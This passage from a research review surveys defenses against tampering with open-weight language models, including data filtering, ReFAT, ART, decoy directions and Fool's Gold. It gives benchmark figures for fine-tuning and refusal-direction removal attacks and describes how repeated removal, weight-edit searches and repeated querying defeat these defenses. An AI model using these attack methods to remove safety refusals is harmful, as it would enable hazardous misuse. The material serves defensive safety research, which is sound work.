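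The researchers also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, using the settings recommended by each defense's developers. None withstood the full set of attacks. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, but average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. The seven did not include SEAM, but they did include SDD, a related method meant to make a model's answers worse under harmful fine-tuning. With SDD, the harmfulness scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B ended within 0.04 of those without a defense.

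Many of these defenses were meant for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They searched for the settings of two defenses, Booster and TAR, that worked best against it. Tuned Booster, which is designed to find weights that harmful training steps change less, lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the loss of general ability.

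These gains disappeared under the full-strength LoRA attack, where every score was at least 0.82. The tuned defenses could still be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because it can limit the training and screen the data, which a developer who publishes the weights cannot do.

### Knowledge the model never learned

The defenses described so far all try to protect a model that has already learned the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the material from the training data and trained models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

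Their filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The remaining documents go to a small classifier, which decides whether the text concerns the unwanted subject. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. Many of these were harmless, but the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

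Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so it adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Using it to fix a finished model would require repeating the training.

O'Brien and colleagues designed their tests to measure knowledge rather than skill at multiple choice. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. They removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing all the options together.

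They then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models protected by circuit breakers, which disrupt the processing of hazardous text. The full attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so testing this resistance is inexpensive, and overcoming it with more training might be too.

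Rosati and colleagues obtained a less favorable result. Their strictly filtered model passed 60% on WMDP biology after about 126 steps at the higher of two learning rates, but stayed below 60% for 510 steps at the lower rate. The two studies are hard to compare, because Rosati and colleagues' filtered model started at 40.8%, well above chance, which suggests that their questions were easier to guess. Some of the later gain may also have come from learning how to guess. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that filtered models will generally withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

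Fine-tuning on harmless text distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge more clearly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on general encyclopedia articles, the circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The reasoning behind Deeb and Roger's relearning test implies that the circuit breakers had only suppressed the knowledge, while the filtered models had little to recover.

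The attacker can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because filtering had left their ability to read and reason about biology intact. Models with circuit breakers often failed even when the prompt contained the answer.

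Filtering and circuit breakers therefore complement each other. Models with both also resisted interventions on activations and prompts with worked examples better than models with only one. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts, presumably because the fine-tuning removed the suppression and the abstracts supplied the knowledge.

The researchers also trained models on documents in which a language model had replaced hazardous facts with false ones. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped the models guess.

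A strict projection probably suppresses knowledge more than it removes it, because it leaves most of the computation in place. A researcher could check this with the *Deep Ignorance* models, which O'Brien and colleagues released in filtered and unfiltered versions with the same architecture. The researcher would project a direction for hazardous biology out of the unfiltered model, fine-tune both models on harmless text, and compare their scores. The filtered model would be the control, because it never learned most of the material.

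Such a comparison would be harder to make for toxic language. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields, but it works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A model that already knows the language can learn to write insults from a few examples, so an attacker has little to teach it even if insults were left out of its training data.

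## Protecting refusal from removal of its direction

An attacker can use projection to stop a chat model from refusing, so a developer has to protect refusal. Defenses built to withstand fine-tuning give uneven protection against this attack, and researchers have developed others specifically for it.

### Fine-tuning defenses under projection

Kuo and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and with SEAM, which causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model. They then projected out the refusal direction, one layer at a time. The table shows what percentage of the harmful requests in two test sets each model answered.

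| Model | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13 | 85 | 5 | 97 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 0 | 96 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 4 | 62 |

On a third set, HarmBench, SEAM went from 1% to 93%. The paper gives two different figures for TAR after the attack, 33% and 77%.

The scoring favored the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 combinations of layer and strength on every request and counted a success if any of them worked. No single edited model answered this many requests. Trying 20 randomly chosen combinations still achieved about 60% of the full success rate on average, and trying the ten that had worked best on other requests achieved about 85%. With one edit chosen in advance, SEAM answered 58% of the BeaverTails requests, while TAR answered only 6%, about as many as before the attack. On AdvBench, SEAM answered 84%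 and TAR answered 30%.

TAR therefore gave some protection, but it greatly reduced the model's MMLU score, from 68.0% without a defense to 47.4%. With SEAM, the score was 63.0%.

SEAM is vulnerable to projection because only training steps trigger the damage it builds into the model, and projection involves no training. Resistance to one form of tampering doesn't imply resistance to another, so a defense against projection may not stop fine-tuning either.

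### Training with the direction missing

One way to protect refusal is to remove its direction during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt shift a model's activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction during training could therefore simulate jailbreaks, using far less compute than searching for new jailbreak prompts.

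ReFAT fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and a similar number of harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On some passes over the harmful requests, it removes the refusal direction from the activations at every layer, so the model can produce the refusal only by using other signs that the request is harmful. Training changes the direction, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps. After training, the model runs without this removal.

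The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered when Yu and colleagues removed the direction from the activations of the finished models. Ordinary refusal training used the same data but left the direction in place.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

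MMLU scores changed by less than one point. The attack was the same operation that ReFAT trains against, and Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapted to the defense or fine-tuned the model. Some optimized prompts still succeeded, often by making the model answer in another language or in slang.

Later tests were less favorable. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) attacked the published ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Removing one estimated direction from the activations made it answer only 4.4% of harmful requests. An attacker who re-estimated the direction after each removal reached 60%, and an automated search over weight edits reached 85.3%, close to the 88.7% for the undefended model. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, versus 94.8% for the original. Yu and colleagues had measured no such loss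 on a smaller sample from the same test.

ReFAT did not resist fine-tuning either. It was one of the five robust models in TamperBench, and Hossain and colleagues name only two of the others, TAR and CRL, as partly reducing harmfulness. The original result of 10.4% therefore applies to one fixed attack and is little evidence of what someone with the weights can do.

Kuo and colleagues developed a related method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates projecting the weights instead of the activations. At intervals during training, ART tests the projection at each layer and selects the layer where the projection makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the original weights so that those answers should become less likely after the projection, while also training the unedited model to refuse.

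The next table compares attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again by the percentage of harmful BeaverTails requests answered. In the fine-tuning attack, 10% of the training examples were harmful.

| Defense | Fine-tuning | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

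ART lowered the success rate of projection by 34 percentage points but didn't lower that of fine-tuning. Adding ART to TAR protected against both attacks, though each still worked on a large share of requests. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. The success rate of projection against TAR is 83% here and was 26% before, partly because a different model judged the answers.

Kuo and colleagues found that ART cut the success rate of projection on Gemma 3 1B from 93% to 49%. The protected model also refused 11% of harmless requests, while the original refused none. In these tests, the attacker repeated the same search on the protected model without adapting it to ART.

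### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

If the refusal direction comes from repetitive openings in the training data, as Labunets suggests, more varied refusals should be harder to remove. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues had already tested a similar idea in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then explains why. Another 5,711 harmless examples helped preserve general ability.

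For the attack, they estimated new candidate directions on each model, chose the one that lowered refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the answers coherent, and projected it out of the weights. The table shows refusal rates and MMLU scores in percent.

| Model | Refusal, before | Refusal, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
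| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Refusal fell by less than 10 points in the protected models and by about 80 in the others. The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Projection then did more damage to two of the protected models than to their unprotected versions, which suggests that it removed something those models also needed for other tasks.

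There are three reasons to be cautious about the refusal scores. The judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted a harmless overview with no refusal after it as a refusal. The comparison was with the original models rather than with models trained on equally many short refusals, and in Yu and colleagues' experiment such training alone halved the attack's success on Gemma. Finally, the attacker removed only one direction and did not adapt to the defense. If longer refusals spread the behavior over several directions, the obvious next test is to remove several.

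Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the effect to the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Projection shortened this distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 13% in the protected version. The Llama figures fit this explanation less well. After projection, the unprotected Llama model had largely stopped refusing, yet its distance was still 83.3, larger than the protected model's 74.6 before any attack. Distances in differently trained models may not be comparable, but a large distance isn't enough to make a model refuse.

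### Misleading the search for the direction

A developer can make the refusal direction hard to find instead of changing how the model refuses. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), a method from Muhamed and colleagues, distorts the difference of means that attackers usually use to estimate the direction.

DDO takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each one reads the component a of its input along the refusal direction r and writes along a decoy direction u, which is perpendicular to r. The amount it writes is

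s · βa² / (1 + e^(−βa))

where s and β are positive constants. For large positive a this is close to sβa², and for large negative a it is close to zero. Harmful requests have a large component along r, so they trigger a large decoy, while harmless requests trigger a small one.

Suppose harmful requests have an average refusal component of 4, harmless ones have 0, and the neuron adds a decoy of 4² = 16. The attacker measures v = 4r + 16u, where r is the true refusal direction and u is the decoy direction. This vector has length √272 ≈ 16.5, so its cosine similarity with r is only 4/16.5 ≈ 0.24. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general bound on how far the attacker's directions can overlap with refusal when the decoys dominate the measured difference.

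But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If the activation is 4r + 16u when the attacker projects out v, the projection removes all of it, because it lies entirely along v. If the decoy is absent and the activation is just 4r, the projection removes only 0.24² ≈ 6% of the refusal component. In this simple case, the defense works only if the decoy is large while the attacker measures the direction and smaller once the edit is in place. That could happen if edits to earlier layers remove the signal that triggers the decoy.

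DDO also simulates the attack while choosing the decoy directions, and adjusts them so that the attack changes the model's predictions as little as possible. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time against random perpendicular decoys and 1.8% of the time against optimized ones.

The table compares defenses for this model. The attack columns show the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, and the last column shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered. RepBend is a safety-training method that reshapes the model's activations. The DDO result for repeated removal comes from a version with eight groups of decoys, and the other DDO figures come from a version with one.

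| Defense | One removal from activations | Automated weight edits | Repeated removal, worst case | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not reported | 68.1 | 94.8 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 66.8 | 91.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 67.6 | 95.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 64.4 | 98.4 |

All four defenses perform almost equally well against a single removal of the refusal direction. Their results differ sharply against the automated weight edits, and repeated removal defeats all of them on most requests. DDO's main advantage is speed, since one optimization run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses. It also held the success rate of a single removal to 8% or less on five other models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

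The attacker in these tests knew that the developer had used DDO but did not have the original model and did no fine-tuning. Attacks that tried to identify and disable the decoy neurons recovered only part of the harmful behavior. Protecting against the removal of several directions at once requires several strong decoys, but adding decoys weakens each one. If the total strength is B, each of k equally strong decoys has a strength of B/√k. In one test, going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of removing a single direction from 10% to 27% and lowered the success rate of removing sixteen from 5% to 2%.

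Other methods also try to hide the direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and corrects the later layers to match. Refusal after projection improved by only 2.2 points on Llama 3 8B, and by 14.7 points on Gemma 2 9B, which lost more ability. *INSEP* (2026) describes training that brings harmful and harmless activations closer together along the estimated direction, so an attacker has less of a difference to measure. Refusal must then depend on other structure in the activations, possibly including the nonlinear patterns that LEACE leaves in place.

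### Making the answers unreliable

Russinovich assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. The defense, Fool's Gold, trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests after its refusal is removed. The first stage of training projects out the refusal direction and teaches the edited model to give answers with an error in one critical element. At the same time, it teaches the unedited model to keep refusing hazardous requests and to answer harmless ones as before. In the second stage, the edited model generates its own answers, and training favors the flawed ones over the usable ones.

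Seven of eight models with 9 to 122 billion weights met the study's criteria. After a fresh projection, 51 to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests in chemistry and biology contained a flaw that a language-model judge considered fatal to the procedure. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under attack. A human expert confirmed 86% of the fatal verdicts in a sample but also found flaws the judge had missed in answers from both defended and undefended models. Adjusting for the expert's ratings roughly halved the estimated gain.

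The protection's side effects on the released models were mostly small. Refusal rates changed by at most 2 percentage points, and scores on a math test fell by no more than 2 points. However, even without an attack, gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values for harmless laboratory protocols about 5 percentage points more often than before.

Russinovich tested attackers who knew about the defense. Combining 64 answers to the same request produced a fully usable procedure for 8% of the tested requests on Qwen3 14B but 63% on Qwen3.5 27B, so a defense that works against a single question can fail when the attacker asks repeatedly. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3 14B on another model's hazardous answers reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. By design, the defense does nothing against jailbreak prompts, and it fails if the original model is public, because the attacker can use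 that one instead.

A wrong procedure can still be dangerous. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs could have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. People who download a modified copy without knowing about the defense may also believe the false answers.

### When the unwanted behavior has several carriers

ReFAT resembles the experiments in which Glass and colleagues saw refusal return after routine training. In both, researchers removed the refusal direction and trained the model on data that contained refusals, though ReFAT used a far larger share of them. ReFAT's success makes it more plausible that refusal returned along other directions in Glass and colleagues' experiments. Training on toxic text could likewise restore toxicity along other directions after a developer has projected it out.

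Projection during training had the opposite effect in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, where it reduced misaligned answers. One difference is that their training data contained only insecure code and no misaligned answers. The model still partly learned to write insecure code. Projection may therefore be better at blocking a side effect of training than behavior shown directly in the training data, although Nadaf's broader projection blocked both.

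In a small experiment by Russinovich, projecting out the refusal direction could either remove a behavior or switch it on, depending on how the model had been trained. Qwen3 14B learned to write a harmless marker, unrelated to refusal, in response to certain prompts. After ordinary training it wrote the marker in 78% of its answers, and projecting out the direction reduced this to 0.1%. When the model learned the marker with the direction already projected out, it wrote the marker in 0.6% of its answers before the same edit and nearly 100% after it.

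The wrong answers produced by Fool's Gold are also easier to detect than to remove. Given correct labels, a linear classifier using the activations of the defended Qwen3 14B could distinguish flawed answers from the rest with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet Russinovich found no small set of directions whose removal restored correct answers. Removing directions chosen using correct labels worked at most about 9 percentage points better than removing random ones. A developer who finds a direction that reliably indicates toxicity therefore can't assume that projecting it out will stop the toxic text.

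Repeated removal eventually stopped models from refusing most requests, even when they had been trained to protect refusal. This offers some hope to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous behavior, but the developer needs to eliminate nearly all of it, while an attacker can be satisfied with a model that answers 60 or 70% of harmful requests. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, models still refused 25 to 42% of requests even at the attacker's best round. By the eighth round, conversation scores for RepBend and circuit breakers had also fallen from 7.7 out of 10 to about 6.
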